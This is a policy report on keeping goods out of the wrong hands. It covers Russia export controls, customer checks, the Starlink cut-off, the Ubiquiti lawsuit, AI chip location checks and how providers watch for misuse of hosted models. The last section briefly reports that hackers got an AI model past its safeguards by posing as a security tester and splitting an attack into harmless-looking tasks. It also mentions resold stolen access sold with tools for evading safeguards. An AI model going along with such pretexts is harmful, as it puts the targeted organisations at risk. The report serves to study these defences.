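Since 2022 the United States has also required licences to export goods under certain customs codes to Russia. The rules apply whether or not the exporter knows of a military use. The codes cover many goods that few people would think of as weapons parts, including rubber gaskets and presses for bending metal.

BIS, the EU, Japan and the UK picked the items from this much larger set that Russia most wants for its weapons. The resulting Common High Priority List has 50 six-digit customs codes in four tiers, according to BIS. The first tier contains items that are critical to precision-guided weapons and that Russia does not make itself, such as integrated circuits. Six-digit codes are broad. One covers processors and controllers of nearly every kind, so the microcontrollers in washing machines and missiles share a code.

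For these items, BIS recommends more than checking the customer's name. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Joins with Allied and Partner Countries* (2023) advises exporters to find out when a new customer was founded, and to look more closely at any company founded after the invasion of 24 February 2022. Exporters should also get a certificate from buyers in countries outside the coalition that controls exports to Russia. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *New BIS Best Practice for Preventing Diversion to Russia* (2023), the customer promises, among other things, that the item will not end up in Russia, Belarus or occupied parts of Ukraine, or in missiles or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. A named representative of the customer signs the certificate and gives a phone number.

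BIS also shares some of its information with sellers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Avoid Export Diversion to Russia with Enhanced Screening* describes "red flag letters", in which BIS tells a company that one of its customers may have illegally re-exported the same type of item the company sells them. In other letters, BIS names suspicious foreign firms that are not on any public list. A seller could hardly discover this information on its own, but it benefits only if BIS writes to it.

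Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain goods, including the high-priority items, have had to include a contract clause forbidding buyers to re-export them to Russia or for use there. This no-re-export clause is required for sales to most countries outside the EU, but not to partners such as the United States and Japan. The contract must provide adequate remedies if the buyer breaches the clause, and the exporter must tell the authorities once it learns of a breach. Under the European Commission's model wording, the exporter can respond to a breach by ending the contract and claiming a penalty, and the buyer must do its best to stop later resellers from defeating the clause.

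The exporter can enforce the clause, but may not be able to enforce a bare assurance. Like Infineon's "No Russia" clause, however, it doesn't bind wholesalers that never signed it.

### How orders get past the checks

The easiest check to pass is a tick-box on a web page. The victims' lawyer in the Texas case alleged that this was the only check on bulk orders. EMSNow's *Ukrainians sue US chip firms for powering Russian drones, missiles* reports Intel's reply that distributors and system makers sell most of its general-purpose products, and that it can't always know or control what people build with them. If the allegation is right, the tick-box may still have been legally sufficient for many orders, because sellers are allowed to believe their customers when nothing looks wrong. But a web shop may ship an order without any employee looking at it, in which case nobody would notice if something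 did look wrong.

More formal paperwork also fails to protect a seller who has reason to disbelieve it. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, sold to a Chinese customer called CSCC, an alias of a military university on the Entity List, and later moved the business to another firm, Phytium. Cadence had a letter of assurance from CSCC and end-use certificates from Phytium. According to Mondaq's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*, these documents didn't protect Cadence, partly because an employee had described CSCC and Phytium internally as "the same customer".

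Screening customers against a list identifies only those who are on it, and a sale to an unlisted customer may still need a licence. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio firm with nine employees, supplies parts for machines that make the tops of drinks cans. Its Russian customer got a new owner in 2022. The firm searched the Consolidated Screening List for the new owner from time to time and found no match, because the company was not listed. But some of the parts needed a licence for any buyer in Russia, and the firm had not applied for one.

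Container Manufacturing's bank then refused two payments from Russia, citing an "embargo", and the company asked whether its customer would reissue the orders in a partner's name. A Turkish construction company paid instead. The shipping papers described it as a "direct consumer", although earlier papers had called a similar intermediary a reseller. BIS treated the last two exports as knowing violations. Export Law Blog's *Ohio Company Settles Charges for Exports of Can-Making Equipment to Russia* accepts that the firm broke the rules but doubts that it did so knowingly. It argues that the bank would not have known the parts' customs codes and may have wanted to avoid any business with Russia. That is a fair reason to doubt the bank's letter as evidence of the firm's knowledge, but it doesn't explain the new description on the shipping papers.

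New shell companies are a harder problem because a trader can register one faster than officials can list it. In June 2024 BIS began listing addresses on their own as well as names, starting with eight in Hong Kong that it linked to large shipments to Russia. Any company using one of those addresses then needed a licence. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, the camera maker, by then called Teledyne FLIR, asked its software vendor soon afterwards whether the screening program covered the new entries, and the vendor said it was working on it. Between June and December, Teledyne FLIR made eight shipments of thermal cameras to one of the eight addresses. An employee first saw an alert about that address in February 2025.

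Lists also go out of date when officials stop adding to them. YAC News reports that the Entity List had no additions for more than a year until 25 November 2026, when seven companies were added, all accused of diverting advanced computing chips. A September 2025 rule would have helped by making exporters check who owns foreign firms, so that a blacklisted company could not buy through a subsidiary. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule for a year.

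Western parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries on their way to Russia, but the checks end at the first dishonest one. If the second of four is dishonest, only the maker and the first distributor will ask sincere questions, and the first distributor's customer will have convincing answers ready. The dishonest firm may be in the seller's own country. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Eleview, a freight forwarder in Virginia, pleaded guilty over schemes to send more than $6 million of sensitive technology to Russia through third countries with false export papers. A shop that delivered a parcel to a forwarder's warehouse in Virginia could have thought the sale was domestic.

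### Penalties

The table shows the six corporate penalties, totaling about $5.6 million, that BIS has imposed since January 2025 over exports to Russia. Gibson Dunn lists the first four, and BIS published the other two orders later.

| Firm | Date | Goods | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas Automation | January 2025 | Machine parts, to Russia and China | $1,500,000 |
| Andritz | July 2025 | Refiner plates | $1,577,397 |
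| Hallewell Ventures | September 2025 | An aircraft | $374,474 |
| Eleview | October 2025 | Various controlled items | $125,000 |
| Teledyne FLIR | February 2026 | Thermal cameras, with separate charges over China | $1,000,000 |
| Container Manufacturing | August 2026 | Can-making parts | $1,000,000 |

In February 2026, BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million, 45 times the Russian total, against one company, Applied Materials, for shipping chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company in China.

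The comparison partly reflects priorities, but it also reflects the size of the sales. Applied Materials had shipped about $126 million of equipment, and its penalty was twice that, the legal maximum. Container Manufacturing paid nearly four times the value of its parts. The law allows this because the limit is either twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 for each violation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. With ten violations, the firm could have owed about $3.7 million. Bosch agreed to a proportionally smaller penalty of $36 million over its shipment of about $72 million of sensors to the Chinese company Huawei, as BIS (2026) announced in June.

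None of the six firms in the table is a chipmaker, although American chips are the parts that investigators most often find in Russia's newer drones. A chipmaker that sells to a distributor in Malaysia usually has not itself exported anything to Russia, so BIS would have to prove that the chipmaker knew where the chips were going. The firms that BIS penalised were easier to catch because several had dealt with Russia directly or through one intermediary, and at least two reported themselves.

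Other agencies also penalize companies for Russia-related trade. The Treasury fined Haas another $1 million or so. In October 2026, the networking company Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $1.5 million for exports to a company majority-owned by a Russian arms maker, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026). These sums are still small, and BIS's own head of enforcement told Congress that the financial penalties available to him "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", in testimony published by the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026).

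### Why most alarms are false

Even a good check produces many more false alarms than correct ones if few orders are bad. Suppose a large seller receives 100,000 orders a year, of which 100 are meant for diversion. A screen that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest orders would produce 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

| | Diverted | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
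| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| All orders | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged orders, or 1.6%, come from diverters. The screen is still useful, because a flagged order is about 16 times as likely to be bad as a random order. But a seller who refused every flagged order would turn away 62 honest customers for each diverter.

This is a good reason for the official procedure to have sellers ask questions about a red flag before refusing the order. If the questions wrongly clear 10% of the diverters but also clear 98% of the honest buyers, 172 flagged orders remain, 72 from diverters and 100 from honest buyers. Refusing them all then starts to look reasonable. At half an hour for each flagged order, asking the questions takes more than 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

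A large distributor can afford that and spread the cost over many sales more easily than Marta can. If she gets 2,000 orders a year with the same proportion of diverters, two will be bad and about 100 will be false alarms. After 50 innocent explanations in a row, she may well stop reading them carefully. She also has to keep up with the rules. In an earlier case, an American transistor maker paid $3.3 million for exports to Russia because nobody at the company regularly checked for changes to the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Illegal Exports to Russia Hit with $3.3 Million Penalty*. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed while penalties are rising, which is hardest on firms without their own lawyers.

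Sellers can raise the share of alarms that are genuine by checking fewer orders more carefully. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 orders are for high-priority chips from new companies in countries with a lot of diversion, and that 50 of these are bad. The same screen would flag 40 bad orders and about 48 honest ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be genuine. It would miss the other 50 diverters, who ordered something else or used an older company. The high-priority list is based on this trade-off, which seems a good one for a maker of missile-grade chips. Narrower checks help less with motors, since thousands of hobbyists order them in much the same way as an armed group would.

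False alarms affect some honest buyers more than others. A start-up in Istanbul that pays through a relative's business has several red flags, while an old German engineering firm has none. Banks have long closed the accounts of customers whose business seemed not to justify the risk or effort, and in August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that did so for political or religious reasons. A parts seller can be just as cautious, with less scrutiny. Telling refused buyers which documents would change the decision would be fairer, though a seller who explains too much will also help diverters prepare.

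### Identity checks for cloud computing and hosted models

AI suppliers face the same three questions, but can answer different ones.

| Supply | Who the buyer is | Who the final user is | What the use will be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor sold through a distributor | Usually known | Rarely known | Rarely known |
| Rented computing power | Can be verified | May be hidden behind a reseller | Scale is visible, purpose usually isn't |
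| Hosted model | Can be verified | May be a customer's customer | Requests are visible, intentions aren't |
| Public download | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed bank-style identity checks for cloud computing. The rule would have required American providers of rented computing power, and foreign firms reselling it, to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement on the day he took office, but the identity checks were based on an older order.

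US policy on cloud computing has since developed mainly through export controls. Under a red flag that BIS added in January 2025, providers who help a foreign company train certain advanced models should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. But that flag depends on the model-weight control in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS decided not to enforce. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that the agency planned to rescind the rule formally by the end of September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud.

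BIS's interim rule of November 2026 partly achieves this without a new law. A data centre must find out where its customers are headquartered, at least for large contracts, to know whether it needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to a Chinese-headquartered company. A customer that rents a few chips for an afternoon would probably fall below the threshold.

Providers of hosted models have written their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require a government-issued identity document from organisations seeking to use some of its more advanced models through its programming interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to open many accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they are based, that are more than half owned by firms in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. This resembles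 the ownership rule that BIS introduced the same month and then suspended. Since 2022 Microsoft has required customers to apply for access to its facial recognition service and say what they want it for.

### Vetted access

A provider with 100 million users can't investigate each of them. If one in 100,000, or 1,000 people, wanted to do serious harm, a screen as good as the parts seller's would catch 800 of them and wrongly flag about five million other users. Vetted access avoids much of this problem by applying the strictest checks only to the most dangerous capabilities. The provider gives ordinary users a model that refuses certain requests and offers a less restricted one to people who can show a good reason for needing it.

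Knowing the customer matters in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often need the same help. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for security work with fewer refusals. Two months later Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's approach is much easier to police but excludes independent researchers who find flaws in smaller programs.

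Customer checks are older in biology, where many companies that make DNA to order screen both the sequence and the customer. A request for part of a dangerous virus leads to questions about the customer's laboratory. When Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, it allowed exemptions for vetted users whose legitimate work the filters would block. A university address and a supervisor's confirmation are reasonable evidence that somebody is a virologist, but weaker evidence of what that person will do. A vetted account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one.

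An account that passes every check can still be diverted to somebody else later, because its owner sells access or someone steals the password. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it said had used stolen customer credentials to get into its hosted AI service, and had resold the access along with tools for evading the service's safeguards. Even perfect checks on the original customers might not have prevented this.

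Resale can also be a business. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Some of the access came through proxy services, which buy accounts in bulk and pass on other people's requests. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The proxy looks like the customer to the provider, just as Islamic State's front companies looked like the customers to sellers of drone parts.

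### Public downloads

A KYC check works only if the supplier can still refuse the customer. A developer who lets anyone download a model's weights can't refuse anyone, and often knows only the downloader's IP address. US export rules don't help much, because they generally don't apply to software that its developer has published for anyone to download.

The developer of an open-weight model can ask for a name, country and employer before allowing a download. That might discourage casual misusers, but a determined one can invent the answers or get the file from someone who has already downloaded it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

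Better vetting would not have helped for long. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, each with only a 0.1% chance of passing the weights on. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 10,000 people, a leak is almost certain, and a single leak can make the weights available to everyone the developer refused. Marta's checks are still useful if they miss some buyers, because each order she refuses keeps motors out of a weapon unless the buyer finds them elsewhere.

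Other suppliers may then have to do some of the checking. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so someone who wants to misuse one may have to rent that power from a data centre that checks its customers. A smaller model will run on an ordinary laptop, so its user can avoid this check.

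## Monitoring and disabling products after sale

Customer checks happen before supply and depend largely on what the buyer says. End-use monitoring means checking where a product is and how people use it after supply. It can catch a buyer who answered honestly before the sale but later resold the goods to an arms factory.

Being able to detect misuse is different from being able to stop it. An inspector who finds a night-vision scope with an army that isn't supposed to have it can report it but can't switch it off. A satellite operator can cut off every terminal in a district without knowing how any of them is being used.

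### Government inspections

The United States runs three large monitoring programmes for exports.

| Programme | Department | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | State | Arms that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers |
| Golden Sentry | Defense | Arms that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments |
| End-use checks | Commerce, through BIS | Dual-use goods |

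In a Blue Lantern or BIS check, officials contact or visit the foreign buyer, either before the government grants a licence or after the goods arrive. They check whether the company exists, whether it placed the order and whether it still has the goods. The State Department has typically made a few hundred Blue Lantern checks a year, out of tens of thousands of licence applications, and has reported problems in very roughly a fifth of the checks. BIS made more than a thousand checks a year in the early 2020s, with only about a dozen officers posted abroad.

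An unfavourable finding doesn't always mean diversion. The named buyer may never have heard of the order, or may refuse to answer. Officials also choose to check deals that already look suspicious, so the failure rate is weak evidence about exports as a whole.

Inspectors need the host country's permission, which China often delayed. Under a policy BIS introduced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. That December, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had prevented checks. The threat of losing future supplies led China to allow more visits, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after confirming that they were genuine.

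Golden Sentry staff count the most sensitive weapons, such as Stinger missiles, by serial number, which is difficult in a war. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion of such equipment that the United States had given Ukraine. The inspector general did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the weapons, and an overdue inventory isn't evidence of theft.

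Even a complete inventory can miss misuse. In *Northern Triangle* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how Guatemalan officials had used American-supplied jeeps to intimidate the US embassy in 2018. Golden Sentry staff were checking whether recipients kept equipment secure and accounted for, rather than how they used it, so the jeeps could have passed inspection despite the misuse.

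A maker can monitor a connected product remotely. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. When some reached Chechnya, the thieves found that somebody had locked them remotely. This was an easy case because the dealer knew which machines were missing and no legitimate customer was using them.

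### Starlink terminals on Russian drones

SpaceX faced a much harder version of the problem in Ukraine. It doesn't offer its Starlink satellite internet service in Russia, but the service had to work on the front line because Ukraine's army depended on it. Terminals smuggled to Russian troops there could therefore connect too.

Russian frontline troops had Starlink terminals by 2023, smuggled in through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink*. Soldiers used them to stream drone video to command posts, where officers watched it and directed small assault groups.

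Russia later put terminals on the drones themselves. It had first fitted attack drones with mobile modems and Ukrainian SIM cards, and Ukraine responded by disabling cards that moved at high speed. In autumn 2025 Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, began mass-producing cheap Molniya-2 drones with Starlink antennas and extra batteries, which let operators chase moving targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. Russia also attacked trains with Geran drones fitted with antennas.

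At the end of January 2026, SpaceX introduced a speed limit for Starlink terminals in Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* puts the limit at about 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, just below the cruising speed of Russia's fixed-wing strike drones. Meduza says a terminal restarted if it exceeded 90 for two minutes. By that account, a drone flying at 120 would cover four kilometres before losing its link. SpaceX could apply the limit without knowing who owned a terminal, but the limit also affected Ukraine's own fast drones, and a Russian operator could try to get around it by flying slowly.

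The larger change followed in early February, when SpaceX disconnected every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list of verified terminals compiled by the country's defence ministry. A person with one terminal could register it online, but anyone with several had to bring them to a government service centre, so that collaborators couldn't register a batch for the Russian army from home. On 4 February Russian military bloggers reported that troops at the front had lost their connections.

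Both sides described the effects as severe, though neither published measurements. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry said assaults had stopped in many areas. A Moscow politician complained of "a hellish mess", and Russian soldiers asked the public for money to buy replacement equipment. A pro-Ukrainian partisan group claimed that Russian units had lost contact and killed 12 of their own men, but The War Zone could not verify this. Ukraine had reason to exaggerate, but the Russian complaints suggest that the cut-off probably had a substantial effect. Comparing the number of drone strikes far behind the front before and after the cut-off would better show how much harm it prevented.

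The cut-off also disconnected Ukrainian soldiers who had not yet registered. Many had bought their terminals themselves or received them from volunteers, and some feared that the government would use the register to confiscate them. Officials updated the register only once a day, so even a registered user might have to wait for service.

Suppose 100,000 terminals are working in a region and the enemy is using 5,000 of them. If the operator blocks only the terminals it has identified as the enemy's, and it can identify 60% of them, the enemy can still use 2,000, but few friendly users lose service. If the operator blocks every terminal that isn't on an approved list, all 5,000 lose service, except any that were registered fraudulently. But if 4% of the friendly users haven't registered, 3,800 of them lose service too.

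Ukraine's own reliance on Starlink largely explains the delay in cutting off Russian users. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drone operations. SpaceX could see the terminals but needed Ukraine's help to tell those donated by volunteers from those that had been smuggled. By January 2026 Russian drones had made inaction more dangerous, and Fedorov, by then defence minister, wanted a register of terminals. It is still hard to see why he and SpaceX could not have started one in 2024, when they already knew about the smuggling. Meduza says that SpaceX had appeared willing to ignore the problem.

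Russian forces could instead communicate by extending civilian fibre-optic lines towards the front, setting up chains of radio repeaters or using relay drones, but these methods took more work. Russia's existing satellites were too slow to replace Starlink, and in February Meduza reported that production of satellites for Rassvet, a planned Russian equivalent, had not begun. By the end of September Ukraine was preparing to give Washington details of the companies and people supporting Rassvet, according to *Ukraine urges US sanctions on Russia's Starlink knockoff amid drone threat* (Laichter, 2026). SpaceX may therefore have won Ukraine months or years, depending on how fast Russia builds a substitute.

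### Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti

Russian soldiers asked for replacements that included radio bridges, and Ubiquiti reportedly makes most of the radio bridges at the front. On 11 August 2026, nine Ukrainians, two of them children, sued the company in federal court in New York over five drone attacks that killed two men and injured several other people. The *Complaint* (2026) by their lawyers, DiCello Levitt, argues that Ubiquiti could see that its antennas were in Russian hands and could have disabled many of them.

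The allegation that Ubiquiti could detect its devices rests on telemetry, the data a device sends back to its maker. The plaintiffs say that Ubiquiti's antennas contact its servers for software updates and report their serial number, model and location to the nearest city. They also say that Ubiquiti stopped sending updates to Russian internet addresses in about September 2025, which they regard as proof that it could detect the devices. Hunterbrook Media, which published the original investigation in January 2026, inferred this block from complaints on a Russian forum. If the inference is right, Ubiquiti can recognise a Russian internet address, but that doesn't show it can find an antenna on a front-line mast, which may connect through another country or never contact the company.

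The plaintiffs also accuse Ubiquiti of continuing to supply distributors whose goods reached Russia. Russian customs recorded $28 million of Ubiquiti imports in the 26 months after the invasion, about 66% more than in the 26 months before. According to the complaint, the Czech distributor Discomp shipped to a Russian reseller directly, then through a Turkish freight company and, after the United States sanctioned that company, through another Turkish one. A Kazakh company that supplied another Russian reseller was registered eight days after the US export ban. The plaintiffs say Ubiquiti could have ended its contract with Discomp but still hadn't done so in July 2026, six months after the investigation named it.

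The plaintiffs convert the $28 million into more than 150,000 radio bridges, but the customs total covers all Ubiquiti products, so their estimate assumes that Russia bought only radio bridges, at about $187 each. Hunterbrook Media also found that Ubiquiti had sent distributors a notice warning them not to sell to Russia, and that two sellers refused when a reporter posed as a Russian customer. Its affiliate Hunterbrook Capital had bet against Ubiquiti's shares, which fell 8% on the day of publication, according to the complaint. Readers can check the customs records for themselves, but the bet is a good reason to look for facts that the reporters may have left out.

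The plaintiffs' final allegation is that Ubiquiti failed to include a kill switch, a function that lets a maker disable a device remotely. They say Ubiquiti could have added one through its normal updates, along with a list of approved devices, and that SpaceX has proved the idea works. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, while two radio bridges can communicate without Ubiquiti. Soldiers could avoid the kill switch by keeping the old software or keeping the antennas off the internet. Ubiquiti could require every device to renew its permission regularly, but that would also cut off honest users in remote places, who buy radio bridges because their connections are poor.

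The complaint contains eight claims. The first two are negligent entrustment and public nuisance. In the third and fourth, the plaintiffs focus on the missing kill switch, arguing that the antennas are defective without one whether or not Ubiquiti was careless, and that Ubiquiti was careless to design them without one. The fifth seeks damages for two women who were present when drones killed one's husband and wounded the other's. In the last three, the plaintiffs accuse Ubiquiti of helping Russian forces commit assault (putting people in fear of an imminent strike), battery (physically harming them) and the deliberate infliction of emotional distress.

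The plaintiffs want more than $75 million in compensation, punitive damages, and an order requiring Ubiquiti to add the kill switch and the list. A court that granted that order would be designing a safety feature for a product already in use around the world.

Ubiquiti had not filed a response or commented by 18 August, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*, and no US or EU authority had charged it over exports connected with the war. The company has said before that it can't see what its distributors' customers buy. The legal note in its annual report, published later in August, describes three patent disputes but not this case (Ubiquiti, 2026). Ubiquiti says there that it knows of no litigation that would materially harm its finances. It also warns investors that its administrative staff may be too small to handle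 unexpected compliance requirements. The plaintiffs allege that one person in New York was responsible for compliance.

Ubiquiti had already paid $504,225 in 2014 to settle a US Treasury case over products that reached Iran through distributors in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury found that the company had no sanctions compliance programme at the time. That case makes it harder for Ubiquiti to say that it did not expect diversion through distributors.

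### DJI's no-fly zones

Geofencing is a softer form of control that uses software to stop a device from working in certain places. For about a decade, DJI built no-fly zones into its drones, so that a drone near a major airport would not take off. In 2017, when Islamic State was dropping grenades from quadcopters, users noticed that DJI had added large parts of Iraq and Syria to these zones. But geofencing works only if the drone can determine its location, and companies openly sold software that removed the limits.

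In March 2022 Fedorov asked DJI to block Russia's DJI drones from flying in Ukraine. DJI replied that it could set up a no-fly zone over the country if the government formally requested one, but that this would ground every DJI drone there, including Ukraine's. DJI could block flights by location but not for only one side, and Ukrainian soldiers were using thousands of its drones.

DJI has since given up much of this control voluntarily. It replaced most of its no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can dismiss before taking off, first in Europe in 2024 and then in the United States in January 2025. DJI argued that operators should be responsible for where they fly, and that the authorities could now identify drones by the signals they broadcast. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, objected that the automatic limits had prevented accidents by people who didn't know the rules.

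Both arguments are reasonable for careless hobbyists, but they have little to do with armed groups, who could already remove the limits and are unlikely to care about a warning.

### Locating AI chips

An advanced AI chip is worth tens of thousands of dollars and usually sits in a data centre, so it is much more practical to monitor than a motor. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and House members introduced a companion bill. As introduced, the Act would give the Commerce Department six months from enactment to require that export-controlled chips have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with.

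Asher Brass and Onni Aarne explain one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there, so a smuggler could not pass it off as being in Singapore. The method works less well near borders, and it fails if someone extracts the key and moves it to another device.

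Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing or who is renting it, and doesn't stop it from running. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has strongly opposed building in a kill switch, saying it would give hackers and hostile governments a target. Even location checks can make customers suspicious. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for their market, citing American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. In December it was reported to have built optional location software. Smugglers presumably wouldn't install it, so voluntary software mainly helps honest data centres prove that they still have their chips.

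### Watching for misuse of hosted models

Providers of hosted models can see how customers use them. They typically run classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. Investigators then look at the flagged accounts and search for others with the same payment details, internet addresses or habits. Providers can refuse a request, ban an account, warn victims or pass evidence to the police and other companies.

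OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. The networks included scammers, covert propaganda campaigns, hackers and people linked to governments who wanted help with surveillance. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding assistant to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

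Another Anthropic report, from November 2025, shows both the value of monitoring and its limits. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model did most of the work. The hackers had pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, and had split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned accounts as it identified them and notified organisations over the next ten days. By then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets. Anthropic could still cut off the hackers' access, whereas a motor maker that discovered a misuse so late could do nothing about motors it had already delivered.

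These reports describe the operations that investigators caught, so they can't show how many went undetected. A provider that reports twice as many bans this year may have better detection, more misuse or more customers. Some misusers spread their work over several companies' models, so each provider sees only part of it. A banned user may return with a new account, and some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their requests. A developer can't do any of this monitoring once people are running its published weights on their own computers.

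Monitoring intrudes on the privacy of users who aren't misusing the product. A provider can't look for fraud without examining conversations about illness, divorce and business plans. Automated screening reduces the number of conversations that employees read, but scoring every message is still surveillance.

### From power to duty

Many people feel that a supplier who can stop a harm with a few keystrokes ought to do it. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) argues more generally that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. In his example, a passer-by can save a drowning child by wading into a shallow pond and getting muddy. A supplier made the product and profited from it, so it is more closely connected to the danger than the passer-by, who didn't push the child in.

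American law is less demanding. New York's highest court said in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, the gunmakers' case, that a company generally has no duty to control other people's conduct, even when it is able to in practice. One exception is when the company has real authority over the wrongdoer, as an employer has over its staff. The plaintiffs suing Ubiquiti under New York law will have to fit an exception or persuade a judge that their case is different. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court likewise found that Twitter had no duty to remove terrorists from its platform.

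The law on defective products goes a little further. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary, a seller may have to warn users about a danger it discovers after the sale if the risk is substantial, the seller can identify and reach the people who need to know, and the risk justifies the burden of warning them. The seller does not have to recall the product unless the government orders it to, though it can be liable if it starts a recall voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. These rules protect users who want to avoid the danger, but a warning would not stop a drone operator who is trying to kill someone.

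The ability to stop misuse is too broad a basis for a duty to stop it. SpaceX could always have prevented every misuse of Starlink by switching the service off, but Ukraine's army would have lost its communications. It is more plausible that a supplier should act when it knows, or has good reason to believe, that a serious misuse is happening, and when acting would be effective and do little harm to other people. By this standard, SpaceX had a strong duty to act once Ukraine offered a list of approved terminals, and perhaps an earlier duty to help create one. If the allegations are true, Ubiquiti's clearest duty would be to stop supplying Discomp, because ending one contract would harm few honest users. Its duty to add a kill switch is less clear, because the switch might not work on the antennas that matter most.

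One objection is that this principle rewards suppliers for not monitoring their products. If collecting telemetry creates duties, a company's lawyers may advise it to collect none. Less control can also be a selling point. A Ukrainian signals specialist told Hunterbrook Media that one drawback of Starlink, compared with Ubiquiti's antennas, was that its operator could disable it remotely. Responsibility should therefore depend on what a supplier could reasonably have known and controlled, as well as what it did know and control. That is the purpose of the design claims against Ubiquiti. This doesn't mean every product should report to its maker. Fitting Marta's cheap motors with radios would cost more than many of them are worth, and would track 10,000 customers a year to find a handful.

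A cut-off can also harm people who aren't misusing the product. In October 2026 the video feeds of Ukrainian drones heading for Russian military targets stopped, a commander said in NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*. The drones had lost their connection to Starshield, a satellite service that the Pentagon funds. Whatever the cause, an army that relies on someone else's network can lose it during an attack. A supplier can reduce this danger by giving notice when that is safe, quickly restoring service that it cut off by mistake, and starting with milder measures such as a speed limit. It can do less about disagreements over what counts as misuse, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its model.

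Suppliers can also abuse the power to disable products. Meduza says that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had Starlink coverage in Crimea disabled to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. Musk has said that coverage there was never on and that he refused a request to activate it. On either account, one businessman decided whether an army could carry out an operation. In Poland, security researchers reported in 2023 that trains made by Newag contained code that locked them after they had spent time at competitors' repair workshops. Newag denied responsibility.

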